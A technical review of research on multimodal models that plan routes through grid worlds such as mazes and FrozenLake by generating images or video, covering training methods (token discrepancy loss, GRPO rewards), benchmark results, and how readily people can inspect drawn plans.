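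Zhou and colleagues also compared the single edit directly with drawing one picture per move. Both versions started from BAGEL and trained on the same 3×3 hexagonal mazes with the same budget. The scores below come from five attempts per maze and cover all sizes up to 16×16.

| Maze shape | Single edit | One picture per move | Pictures per solution, when drawing each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagons | 23.3% | 18.7% | 29.3 |
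| Rings | 8.3% | 0% | 40.7 |
| Squares | 30.0% | 5.7% | 36.5 |
| Triangles | 40.1% | 5.7% | 32.7 |

The single edit took about 7.5 seconds. The step-by-step version took 288 to 710 seconds for a full solution, because it generated dozens of pictures and each one took longer than the single edit. At the step-by-step version's speed on square mazes, the four pictures for the example lake would take nearly a minute.

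The test is hard for the step-by-step version because it learned from tiny mazes and then had to continue from its own pictures for 30 or 40 moves. An error in any picture could ruin the later ones. A model trained on longer routes might do much better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that drawing every step is enough alone to make a planner more accurate.

### Drawing a continuous video

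In *Thinking in Frames*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a 5-billion-parameter video model, to show an icon sliding through a maze. The 4,000 training mazes ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 and needed at most 12 moves. To score a video, a program tracks the icon and compares its path with the correct one, ignoring speed. The table gives exact-match scores, with *Visual Planning* as the example of a method that generates one picture per move.

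| System | Output | 3×3 to 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 6×6, with 13 to 18 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | Video | 96.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 42.0% |
| *Visual Planning* | One picture per move | 73.5% | 14.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text | 58.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with coordinates | Text | 72.0% | 33.2% | 22.0% | 0% |

The video model led by a wide margin on larger mazes. It also scored 95.5% on mazes of familiar size with unseen icons. As with VBVR-Pro, however, the systems were built on different pretrained models, so the table can't show how much of the lead comes from using video.

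Longer videos helped up to a point. The model had trained on 81-frame videos, and its results on unfamiliar mazes improved steadily as the researchers raised the length from 61 frames to 121. At 141 frames, its scores on long routes were lower than at 121 but still higher than at 81. When the researchers varied the number of frames per move, nine worked best on long routes, while eleven, which produced videos of up to about 200 frames, gave worse results. They attribute the decline to how the model encodes a frame's position, which doesn't extend well to lengths far beyond those in training.

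In some of the longer videos, the icon set off in the wrong direction, stopped, turned round and took the right path. None of the training videos contained such a correction. *Thinking in Frames* takes this as a sign that the model simulates the route as it goes and that the middle frames help it correct the plan.

That reading may be too simple, because the frames a viewer watches and the denoising steps that produce them are separate timelines. A change of direction halfway through the clip need not mean that the model changed its plan halfway through the computation. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) found that a video model settles on its route in the first denoising steps and spends most of the remaining steps improving the image. The early choice isn't always final, though. After reinforcement learning, one of the VBVR-Pro video models corrected a wrong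 answer in a colour puzzle at step 6 of 30, while the version without that training kept its first choice to the end.

Newman and colleagues also found that their models failed abruptly once a route reached about 12 steps. To handle longer routes, they generated several candidate plans, kept the promising ones, and started a new video from the last frame of a successful one. This raised accuracy on long mazes from 7% to 67%. An inspector would then need to check that the maze stays the same from one clip to the next.

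Video has a further weakness when the whole scene changes. In *Thinking in Frames*, the same researchers asked models to slide the seven pieces of a tangram into an outline. An image-editing model that drew only the finished puzzle solved 76.0% of new outlines, while the video model solved 60.8%, partly because pieces lost their shape as they moved. The editing model was four times as large, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using video either. The researchers still favour video for inspection because it shows how the scene changes.

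### When a person must inspect the plan

A single picture works well for a route across a lake that doesn't change. The inspector can see the whole route at once and has only one drawn lake to compare with the original. With four separate pictures, the inspector has to check each one, and the hole could disappear from any of them. A large maze may need forty pictures. A drawn route works least well when the path crosses itself or doubles back, because the line no longer shows the order of the moves. A written list of moves can supply the order, but it may not match the line.

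Drawing one picture per move is worthwhile when the plan changes the world in ways that matter later. If an agent has to pick up a printer and put it on a table, the inspector needs to know where the agent stood for each action. This format also suits someone who approves moves one at a time, because the inspector can check each picture before the model draws the next, whereas a single edit or an ordinary video clip arrives all at once.

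Drawing only the key states is a reasonable compromise for long plans in which little happens between events. In the printer task, the key states would be the moments just before and after the agent picks up the printer and puts it down. The steps in between need some other check, such as a program that runs the written moves, because the agent can start and end in safe cells and still cross an unsafe one.

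Video is most useful when the movement itself could cause harm, such as when a robot arm has to pass close to a glass. In a grid world, the extra frames add little that a person needs, and they make errors easier to miss. The failures in *Thinking in Frames* include icons that cross a wall, or disappear and reappear elsewhere. At 16 frames per second, a common rate for these models, an 81-frame clip lasts about five seconds, and a jump between two frames lasts a sixteenth of a second. Anyone approving a plan from such a clip should step through it frame by frame or have a program track the icon.

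## Training a model to alternate words and pictures

Drawing a plan in any of these formats takes training. Before the *ThinkMorph* team (Gu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained it further, BAGEL found a safe route on fewer than 1% of the paper's navigation maps. The best-known training method for interleaved planning is Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, which Li and colleagues published in January 2025. Papers on later planners either build on this method or compare their own with it.

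### One written step, one picture

The model receives a question x, made up of a starting picture, a list of moves and several possible outcomes. It writes a first step z₁, draws an image v₁ of the result, writes a second step z₂, and so on until it answers. Two formulas describe the process:

```
v_i      ~  P( v_i     | z_1, v_1, …, v_(i−1), z_i )
z_(i+1)  ~  P( z_(i+1) | x, z_1, v_1, …, z_i, v_i )
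```

P is the model's probability distribution given everything after the vertical bar, and ~ means that the model samples from it. In the first line, the model generates each image from all the earlier steps and images, plus the step it has just written. In the second, it writes the next step from the question and everything produced so far, including the new image. The model needs the starting lake to draw the elf on it, so the published first line presumably leaves out x as shorthand.

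For the moves Down, Right on the three-by-three lake, the model writes "Go down", draws the elf at (1,0), writes "Go right", draws the elf at the hole, and chooses the answer that the elf falls in. The written steps only copy the moves from the question, so only the images show where the elf is.

During training, the earlier images in the sequence are always correct, but during use the model generates them itself. If it draws the elf in the wrong cell after the first move, it continues from that cell. Repeatedly tokenizing and detokenizing the training images prepares the model for blurry images, but not for a misplaced elf.

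### The data and the frozen parts

Li and colleagues built a separate dataset for each environment:

| Environment | Training examples | Test examples | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5,007 | 1,255 | 9.1 |
| MiniBehavior | 6,400 | 1,604 | 7.8 |
| FrozenLake | 6,846 | 1,664 | 6.6 |

The model also needs examples of plans that fail. For MiniBehavior, the researchers took action lists that had worked in one room and replayed them in altered rooms, where the printer or table might have moved or disappeared. For FrozenLake, they kept runs in which the elf fell into a hole and added random moves to the end of about half of them, so the last move alone isn't enough to identify a failed plan.

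They started from Anole-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The public release of Chameleon could not produce text and images in one reply, and ICLR Blogposts' *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* describes how Anole's developers restored that ability. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) uses the same model, partly because Anole works so much like an ordinary language model that existing training software can handle it.

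The fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The image and text tokenizers also stayed frozen. Training could therefore change which image tokens the model predicts, but not how the detokenizer turns them into pixels, so it could not fix blurring that the detokenizer causes, such as a smeared hat on the elf. Training took 40 passes over the data, using 32 graphics processors for the drawing model and 8 for the models that reasoned in text or answered directly.

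### The token discrepancy loss

A language model normally learns through cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. The penalty depends only on that probability, so it is the same whether the rest went to tokens that look almost right or completely wrong. The mismatch between Chameleon's two sets of embeddings makes visually bad substitutes more likely.

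The token discrepancy loss adds a penalty for how wrong the alternatives look. For one image token, let p_k be the probability the model gives to codebook entry k, and let e_k be that entry's visual embedding:

```
d_k  =  MSE( e_correct , e_k )
L_D  =  Σ_k  d_k · p_k
L    =  L_C + L_D
```

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the numbers in two embeddings. It is zero for the correct entry and grows as entries look less like it. L_D is therefore the average MSE between the correct entry and entries sampled from the model's prediction. Li and colleagues sum L_D over all the image tokens and add it to the cross-entropy L_C, which still covers both text and images.

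For example, a codebook might have three entries: plain ice, slightly bluer ice, and the dark edge of a hole. One patch of the image should show plain ice.

| | Distance from correct entry | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ice (correct) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bluer ice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Edge of a hole | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy | | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Token discrepancy loss | | 0.12 | 0.28 |

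Cross-entropy is the same for both predictions, since both give the correct entry a probability of 0.6. The new loss is 0 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12 for A and 0 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.28 for B. The difference matters because some of an image's 1,024 tokens will be wrong. If the model made prediction A for every patch of an empty lake, about 102 patches would show the edge of a hole, compared with about 307 for prediction B. A trained model is far more certain than this about most patches, but a few dark patches in one cell are enough to show a hole that isn't there.

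The two losses also push the model in different directions. A model computes a raw score for each entry, then turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of L_D with respect to the score of entry k is p_k(d_k − L_D). Training moves each score against its slope, so it lowers the scores of entries that are further away than average and raises the scores of those that are closer. For prediction A, the three slopes are −0.072, −0.006 and 0.078, so L_D pushes down hardest on the edge of the hole. The cross-entropy slopes are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so cross-entropy alone would push down hardest on the harmless bluer ice, because it is the more likely mistake.

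The loss measures appearance and doesn't account for the rules of the environment. A missing piece of thin wall can increase the loss no more than an equally visible flaw in the background, even though only the missing wall changes where anyone can go.

Without the new loss, the interleaved model produced much worse pictures, and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 74.7% on Maze, from 95.1% to 72.3% on MiniBehavior and from 85.6% to 72.6% on FrozenLake. The lower scores are close to those of a model that answers without intermediate steps, and on FrozenLake the interleaved model did worse than that model.

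### Text won on two of the three tasks

Li and colleagues compared several ways of training Anole on the same questions. One version, the text reasoner, described the map, with coordinates for the important objects, then updated the agent's coordinates after every move. Another version tracked the agent's coordinates without describing the map. A third trained on sequences that included correct images, but the loss covered only the text, so it learned to use images but not to generate them.

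| Training method | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Text reasoning with a written map | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| Text reasoning without a written map | 70.2% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Images in training, no loss on image tokens | 86.8% | 84.1% | 64.6% |
| Interleaved planning | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

Text reasoning beat interleaved planning on Maze and MiniBehavior, where a short list of coordinates holds almost everything the model needs. Without that list, the text reasoner did worse than the model that answered directly.

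A good part of the improvement on Maze and MiniBehavior may come from training on correct pictures rather than from drawing them at test time. On Maze, the version trained with no loss on image tokens produced no pictures at test time but still scored 15 points higher than direct answers, and interleaved planning added another 6. On MiniBehavior, the corresponding gains were about 12 and 11 points. On FrozenLake, however, the same version scored 13 points lower than direct answers, and only the model that learned to draw scored higher.

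The researchers also gave the trained model's images to GPT-4o, which had no special training on these tasks. GPT-4o improved on its own step-by-step reasoning in text, from 73.9% to 85.6% on Maze, from 46.8% to 64.4% on MiniBehavior and from 46.6% to 80.2% on FrozenLake. The paper describes this as a gain of over 15 points on every task, but the gain on Maze was 11.7 points. GPT-4o still did worse on all three tasks than the small model that drew the images. Its gain shows that another model can interpret the pictures, but the small model had already determined where the moves led.

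### The misplaced holes

FrozenLake is the strongest result for drawing. Text reasoning scored 16 points below direct answers there, and 90.8% of its errors came from writing down the wrong coordinates for holes. On the three-by-three lake, a model might list the hole at (1,2) when it is at (1,1). It would then follow the moves Down, Right correctly but wrongly report that the elf is safe.

Larger lakes have more holes to write down, and the text reasoner's accuracy fell accordingly:

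| Lake size | Direct answer | Text reasoning | Interleaved planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 82.6% | 94.0% | 86.2% |
| 4×4 | 80.4% | 72.3% | 84.0% |
| 5×5 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 83.8% |
| 6×6 | 75.3% | 39.1% | 88.8% |

On the smallest lakes, text worked better than pictures. The interleaved model's performance hardly changed with lake size. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the model only has to alter the part of the picture where the elf moves, and never has to convert a drawing of a hole into coordinates.

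This criticism is fair for one text reasoner, but it applies less to text in general. The text reasoner's weakness was reading the picture, and no version of the experiment gave it a correct list of holes. GPT-5.5's results on maze images also suggest that models have since become much better at reading grids. The two methods tended to fail on different questions. On FrozenLake, at least one of them was right 92.5% of the time, but a real system would need a way to choose between their answers.

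### Harder questions for the same method

The original test gave models the moves and a short list of answers, and it used the environments they had trained on. *SVoT* (Lei, Jiang et al., 2026) removes some of this help. Its mazes include moves that run into walls and leave the agent in place, so adding up the moves no longer gives the answer. Some questions ask for the final state in words instead of offering four choices, and some test sets use longer move lists and more objects than the training data.

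Researchers retrained Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought for these tasks and found that a multiple-choice score could be very misleading. On 6×6 mazes, the model chose the right answer 83.3% of the time but wrote it only 26.7% of the time. The two figures were 63.3% and 40.0% on 6×6 lakes, and 58.3% and 6.7% in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes blocks around a grid. The training set was much smaller than the original, with 500 examples for each environment and grid size. This partly explains the low scores, but it less easily explains the gap between choosing and writing answers.

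Every method in this comparison also received a written description of the starting state, which spared the models reasoning in text at least some of the transcription that had gone wrong before. With that description, GPT-4o, reasoning in text without fine-tuning, answered 83.3%, 80.0% and 60.0% of FrozenLake questions correctly in writing as the lakes grew from 4×4 to 6×6. The retrained drawing model scored 46.7%, 43.3% and 40.0%. It still did better than Anole reasoning in text, so whether words or pictures work better seems to depend on the model.

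Lei and colleagues' own method keeps Anole and the token discrepancy loss but relies more on text. Before each new state, the model writes whether the move is possible and what it changes, for example that the player is at (2,3) with no block above. It then writes a structured description of the new state and draws it. Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes four attempts at the same step, a program scores the text against the correct state and the picture against the correct picture, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

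The share of correct written answers on 6×6 mazes rose to 81.7%. The same model trained without reinforcement learning, for as many passes over the data, reached 38.3%, and a version without pictures reached 70.0%. On longer move lists, the full method dropped to 36.7%. Like the original method, both training stages supply correct earlier states and pictures, so the model never practices recovering from its own mistakes.

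### Models that have to find the route

None of this requires the model to plan, because the question includes the moves. Gu and colleagues object to the original method's text for a related reason. They argue that text and images should each contribute something the other lacks, but the words "Go down" carry the same information as a picture of the elf one cell lower. In ThinkMorph, BAGEL first describes the map roughly in words, then draws the whole route on it with red lines and arrows, and finally checks the route and lists the moves. The team trained it on about 24,000 examples, including 6,000 navigation maps.

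ThinkMorph solved 86.7% of the test maps, while BAGEL trained to reason in text solved 49.2%. But the text version was at a disadvantage because its training examples came from GPT-4.1, prompted to solve each problem step by step, whereas a program written for the task produced the interleaved version's navigation examples. With better examples, the text version might have come closer.

*WM-VLM* (2026) reports that BAGEL, trained on ThinkMorph's navigation data, solved at least 93% of maps at each size up to 5×5, 78% at 6×6 and 61% at 8×8. The paper suggests that much of this success comes from BAGEL's earlier training on large amounts of mixed text and images. BAGEL's training collapsed on puzzles based on Tetris, where that earlier training seems not to have helped.

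*LatentUM* (2026) kept one picture per move and let the model choose the moves. A program generated FrozenLake maps and found a shortest path through each. The model sees only the first picture and learns to produce the moves and the resulting pictures in turn, so it must choose one step at a time. This format can be hard to learn. In tests by Yang and colleagues, BAGEL scored 24% with alternating text and pictures, far below ThinkMorph's score with a single picture of the route. The two teams used different training data, so the number of pictures may not fully explain the gap.

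*Latent Sketchpad* compares words and pictures more cleanly, because the same fine-tuned model can work in text alone or with visual steps. The researchers trained Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL on 47,800 mazes between 3×5 and 5×5, then trained the vision head with the rest of the model frozen. In text alone, Gemma3 solved 70.0% of the test mazes and Qwen2.5-VL solved 52.6%. Visual steps added only 2.2 and 0.4 percentage points. On 200 larger mazes, they raised the number Gemma3 solved from 16 to 20. Adding small distortions to the images in the training sequences made a much larger difference. Without them, Gemma3's score with visual steps fell from 72.2% to 54.2%.

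Two further studies found little lasting benefit on mazes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, trained a unified model to reason either in words alone or in words and images. The images helped on tasks whose states are hard to put into words, but gave no clear advantage on mazes or Sokoban, where a few coordinates are enough to describe the state. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) reports that, compared with reasoning in language, visual steps roughly halved the reinforcement learning a model needed on mazes but did not raise its final accuracy.

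A model may be able to keep the benefit of visual training without generating pictures. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) trained a model on FrozenLake maps from 8×8 to 32×32 to carry visual information in its hidden states instead. It beat image-generating methods by 10.7 percentage points, and the lead grew on larger maps. On accuracy alone, this design would be preferable to one that generates pictures, but a person can inspect the pictures.

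Removing the words can also make little difference, depending on the task. Gu and colleagues trained BAGEL on ThinkMorph's examples with the images kept but the written reasoning removed. It solved 85.5% of the navigation maps, about one percentage point less than when trained with both. On an unfamiliar jigsaw test, however, removing the words lowered its score from 73.3% to 47.3%.

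## Training a model to plan in pictures alone

BAGEL had learned language before Gu and colleagues removed the written reasoning from its examples, so its scores can't show whether a model could plan without words. *Visual Planning*, which Xu and colleagues released in May 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, tests this with the Large Vision Model, which has no language training. The model receives a picture of the starting state and generates a picture of each following state until the plan is complete. If the elf stands at (1,0) in one picture and at (2,0) in the next, the move was Down.

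```
v_i  ~  π( v_i | v_0, v_1, …, v_(i−1) )
```

Here v_0 is the starting picture, the later v's are the pictures the model draws, and π is the model, called a policy in reinforcement learning. The formula has no written steps, so the model chooses each move by drawing its result.

### A model without language

Xu and colleagues could have used a unified model such as Anole, but its language training might have influenced its plans even if it produced only pictures. They used the Large Vision Model instead, although only its 7-billion-parameter version is public. Because this model can't take instructions, it has to learn everything it does with a picture of a lake through training.

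*Visual Planning* treats interleaved planning as a form of reasoning in text. It describes a model using Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought as making its decisions in words and then illustrating them, as if it were calling an external drawing tool. Chengzu Li, a joint first author of the paper, also led the work on that method. The criticism fits planners that write a move and then draw the result. It fits the original method less well, because the written steps there only copied the question and contained no decisions.

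### Learning to draw legal moves

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns what legal moves look like without learning where to go. The researchers listed the possible walks from each starting state and turned them into pairs. Each pair contains the pictures so far and a picture of the next state, which they chose at random when several were legal. On the three-by-three lake, an elf at (0,0) moves down in some examples and right in others. From (1,0), it may continue down or go back up, but it never steps into the hole.

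This produced 170,621 pairs from 4,000 FrozenLake maps, 156,682 from 4,000 mazes, and 90,808 from 1,597 MiniBehavior rooms. The model trained on these pairs for ten passes with an ordinary loss, which penalises it for giving the target picture a low probability. As in Li and colleagues' work, training used LoRA and left the tokenizer and detokenizer frozen.

After this stage, the model draws plausible pictures of a wandering elf. It finds a shortest route on 11.1% of FrozenLake test maps, 9.6% of mazes and 0.5% of MiniBehavior rooms, rates the paper describes as near random.

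### Rewarding progress

The second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that became popular for training language models to reason. Earlier methods usually train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good an output is likely to be. GRPO has no critic, as *Part I* (2025) explains. It samples several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards.

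For the picture planner, one round of training works like this:

1. The model receives the pictures so far from a shortest route, for example the starting lake and the elf at (1,0).
2. It generates ten candidates for the next picture.
3. A program reads each candidate back into grid positions and gives it a reward.
4. The training software makes the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely.

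To measure progress, the program uses breadth-first search to find the number of moves from every cell to the gift. On the example lake, with H for the hole, the numbers are:

```
4 3 2
3 H 1
2 1 0
```

A legal move that reduces the number earns 1, and a legal move that doesn't earns 0. An illegal transition earns −5.

| Next picture, with the elf now at (1,0) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Elf at (2,0), two moves from the gift | 1 |
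| Elf back at (0,0), four moves from the gift | 0 |
| Elf in the hole, or no elf at all | −5 |

From the top left corner, Down and Right both earn 1, because both begin a shortest route. A model trained to imitate one recorded route would incur a loss for drawing the other.

Any picture that the program can't read also counts as illegal. Xu and colleagues think this encourages the model to keep its pictures well structured. That should help a human reader too, but the model is learning to satisfy the program, and a person may look at other parts of the picture.

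### The objective

Each candidate's reward becomes an advantage, a number that tells the training software how far the candidate stands above or below its group. The software then maximises an objective J:

```
A_k  =  ( r_k − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

J    =  average over k of  min( ρ_k·A_k , clip(ρ_k, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_k )
        −  β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

G is the size of the group, here ten, and r_k is the reward of candidate k. The ratio ρ_k compares the candidate's probability under the model being updated with its probability when the model generated it. The objective increases when ρ_k rises for a candidate with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. The clip removes any benefit from moving the ratio more than ε away from 1, which limits how much a single group can change the model. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference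 model. Its weight β is 0.001, so the penalty is weak.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, which makes the method coarse. A picture from the Large Vision Model has 256 tokens, and most of them depict things that did not move. When the elf steps into the hole, GRPO penalizes the tokens for untouched ice in the far corner as much as those that show the elf.

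### A group of ten candidates

Suppose three of the ten candidates show the elf moving down towards the gift, five show it going back up, and two are illegal. The mean reward is (3 × 1 + 5 × 0 − 2 × 5) / 10 = −0.7, and the standard deviation is 2.19.

| Candidate | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Legal, no progress | 5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Illegal | 2 | −5 | −1.96 |

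The five pictures in which the elf walks away from the gift have a positive advantage, so this round of training makes them more likely. They are useless for planning, but they score above the group's average because the two illegal pictures lower it.

With these rewards, a legal move without progress has a positive advantage whenever the group contains fewer than five progressing candidates for each illegal one. This will often happen early in training. Once illegal pictures become rare, the same move has a negative advantage. In a group with six progressing candidates and four that are legal but make no progress, the advantages are 0.82 and −1.22. The reward therefore favours learning the rules first and the route second. A milder penalty would weaken this order. If the penalty for illegal transitions were 1 instead of 5, the five legal moves without progress in the original group would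 have a slightly negative advantage of −0.14.

The penalty of 5 has less influence than it appears to, however, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. In a group with only two reward values, the size of the gap between them cancels out. If nine pictures in a group of ten make progress, the tenth has an advantage of −3 whether it shows a step into the hole or a harmless step back. Rare outcomes also carry extra weight, since every advantage is only 1 or −1 in a group split evenly between two rewards. The textbook describes the same effect in language models, where GRPO gives larger advantages on questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

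*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation. If the software divides by nine instead of ten, the three advantages become 0.74, 0.30 and −1.86, which makes no practical difference.

The baseline matters much more. The formula in the September 2025 version of *Visual Planning* uses the group mean, as does the standard definition in *Part I*. The team also trained with the TRL library, and Hugging Face's documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, describes the library's GRPO implementation as following the paper that introduced the method. Subtracting the group's highest reward instead would give advantages of 0, −0.46 and −2.74, and no candidate could have a positive advantage. Training would then only lower the probability of pictures directly. Good moves would become more likely only to the extent that probability taken from bad pictures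 happened to go to them, and some of it could equally go to bad pictures that were not among the ten candidates.

### Why good routes make a bad start

The researchers began with a model trained on random walks, although they had shortest routes for every map. A second version trained on those routes planned far better, but they did not start from it because of how the advantage is calculated. If all ten candidates are the same, their rewards are the same, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

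A model that has imitated one route per map tends to produce such groups. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly during training and approached zero. If it has settled on a route into a hole, it will take that route on every attempt, leaving no alternative for reinforcement learning to reward. Stopping the imitation earlier didn't solve the problem, because the earlier versions had more variety but also drew many more invalid moves. After training on random walks, the model had almost as much variety as a planner that picks moves uniformly at random, and it drew few invalid moves.

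This explanation is convincing, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured variety and invalid moves but did not compare final scores after reinforcement learning from the two starting points.

They did test whether extra practice at drawing could by itself have produced the later gains, since the random walks supply about thirteen times as many picture pairs as the shortest routes on FrozenLake. They took the model trained on random walks and had it imitate the shortest routes. It did worse on every size of lake than a model that had only imitated the shortest routes, scoring 33.2% on 6×6 maps compared with 58.0%. Random walks seem to help only because reinforcement learning can make use of their variety.

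### Two ways to score a plan

*Visual Planning* reports exact match and progress rate. For a map whose shortest routes have n moves:

```
EM  =  max over shortest routes of   ∏_j  [ v_j is correct ]
PR  =  max over shortest routes of   (1/n) Σ_j  ∏_(k≤j)  [ v_k is correct ]
```

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Exact match multiplies the brackets together, so one wrong state makes the score 0. Progress rate counts the correct states before the first mistake and divides by n. Both compare the plan with whichever shortest route it matches best. A state is correct if its objects are in the right positions, so a smudged elf in the right cell still counts.

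On the example lake, the plan Down, Down, Right, Right scores 1 on both measures. The plan Down, Down, Up, Down scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on progress rate. The six-move plan Down, Up, Down, Down, Right, Right brings the elf safely to the gift, yet it scores 0 and 0.25. A low score can therefore mean that the plan wastes a step or that the elf drowns, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to approve the plan. Reinforcement learning changed the overall scores and also reduced the share of failed plans that contained an illegal transition.

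### What each kind of training achieved

The tests used 1,000 FrozenLake maps, 1,000 mazes and 403 MiniBehavior rooms, with layouts that did not appear in training. The text planner is the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which the researchers trained to write the moves of a shortest route from the starting picture. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Planner | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
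|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 74.5% | 75.8% |
| Pictures, imitation of shortest routes | 75.4% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| Text, imitation of shortest routes | 68.6% | 60.9% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, no training on these tasks | 72.0% | 21.5% | 37.6% |
| Pictures, random walks only | 11.1% | 9.6% | 0.5% |

The picture planner trained with reinforcement learning averaged 80.6% across the three tasks, and the text planner averaged 53.6%. The paper emphasises this gap of 27 percentage points. Among planners trained only by imitation, pictures had almost no advantage over text, averaging 56.1% and scoring slightly lower on Maze. Nearly all of the gap appeared during reinforcement learning, which helped most on MiniBehavior.

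On FrozenLake, failed picture plans tended to go wrong earlier than failed text plans. The text planner had a lower exact match than the picture planner trained by imitation, but a higher progress rate (84.4% versus 79.5%). The averages imply that a failed text plan got about half of the route right before its first mistake, while a failed picture plan got through less than a fifth of it, with or without reinforcement learning. The first pictures in a plan are therefore the most important to check, at least on FrozenLake.

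The researchers also compared individual plans. In one FrozenLake example, the imitation model got stuck at an obstacle, while the model trained with reinforcement learning took a detour and kept making progress. The second stage of that model's training always started from correct pictures on a shortest route, so its ability to continue after a detour may come partly from the random walks, which covered other parts of the lake.

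All these routes are short. The agent starts in a random cell from which it can reach the goal, and the training data average about 3.2 moves per FrozenLake map, 3.6 per maze and 5.7 per MiniBehavior room. The example lake takes four moves, which is more than the FrozenLake average. The high scores come from plans in which an early drawing error can affect only a few later pictures.

### Larger grids

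On FrozenLake, the methods separate as the lake grows:

| Planner | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, reinforcement learning | 97.6% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| Pictures, imitation | 92.0% | 82.8% | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Text, imitation | 97.6% | 86.0% | 56.4% | 34.4% |

On the smallest lake maps, text planning did exactly as well as the best picture planner. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 98.0% on 3×3 maps to 38.8% on 6×6 maps, a decline similar to the trained text planner's. Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern for outcome prediction.

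All four sizes were in the training data. The researchers also tested the picture planners on grids one row and one column larger than any they had trained on, with 250 maps for each task:

| Unseen grid | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 7×7 | 20.4% | 9.6% |
| Maze, 7×7 | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| MiniBehavior, 9×9 | 0.4% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues read these figures as a sign that reinforcement learning captures some of the underlying strategy of planning. The score doubled on FrozenLake, which gives that reading some support. The other two results give it little, since the difference is two mazes out of 250 on Maze and one room on MiniBehavior. In their conference talk, they describe the models trained by imitation as failing completely on unseen sizes, but on mazes the imitation model did about as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning.

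More importantly, both models did much worse on a larger lake. The model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 82.4% to 20.4% on FrozenLake when the grid grew from 6×6 to 7×7. The difficulty of drawing the larger grid may be part of the reason. At 256 tokens per picture, each cell gets about seven tokens on the smaller grid and about five on the larger one, in positions the model has never had to use. A text planner can write "down" just as easily on a larger map, though it still has to read the map.

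The MiniBehavior result also counts against one of the paper's explanations. Among the room sizes used in training, the picture planners did better on 8×8 rooms than on 7×7 ones. The authors suggest that knowledge from smaller rooms carries over to larger ones because every room contains only one table and one printer. If so, it should also have carried over to 9×9 rooms.

The researchers also covered parts of the starting pictures with black or grey patches. In the examples they show, the model kept the visible layout intact and drew a coherent route. They present this as robustness, but it is also a limitation for anyone who relies on the plan, since a model without words can't indicate that part of the lake was hidden.

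### Comparing pictures with text

The comparison between the two kinds of planner can't separate the effect of drawing from the effect of the model, because no single model planned in both ways. The Large Vision Model and Qwen2.5-VL have the same number of parameters, but they differ in architecture and earlier training. *Latent Sketchpad* made the comparison within one model, and the gain from visual steps was far smaller.

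The text planner in the main results also answered without any intermediate steps. When the researchers trained it to describe the FrozenLake map before answering, its score rose from 68.6% to 74.4% using coordinates and to 73.1% using a grid of letters. Both scores are close to the 75.4% of the picture planner trained by imitation.

Xu and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to errors in turning pictures into words. They found that 25.7% of the written coordinate descriptions and 22.3% of the letter grids did not match the real layout. These figures are close to the text planners' failure rates of 25.6% and 26.9%. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because a plan can be right even if the model misreads a cell. In one 3×3 example, the model described a safe corner as a hole and still gave the right route. But the similarity suggests that these planners fail mostly because they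 misread the map, and that they could do much better with a correct description. The text planners of 2026 read grids far more accurately.

The two kinds of planner differ most under reinforcement learning. The team tried it with text only on FrozenLake, where GRPO brought Qwen2.5-VL to between 54.4% and 60.1%, depending on the reward. That is well above the 8.2% the untrained model scored when it reasoned step by step, but below the 68.6% from imitation. Only the picture planner did better with reinforcement learning than with imitation. The paper again attributes this to misreading the map, since a model that gets the map wrong explores from a state that doesn't exist.

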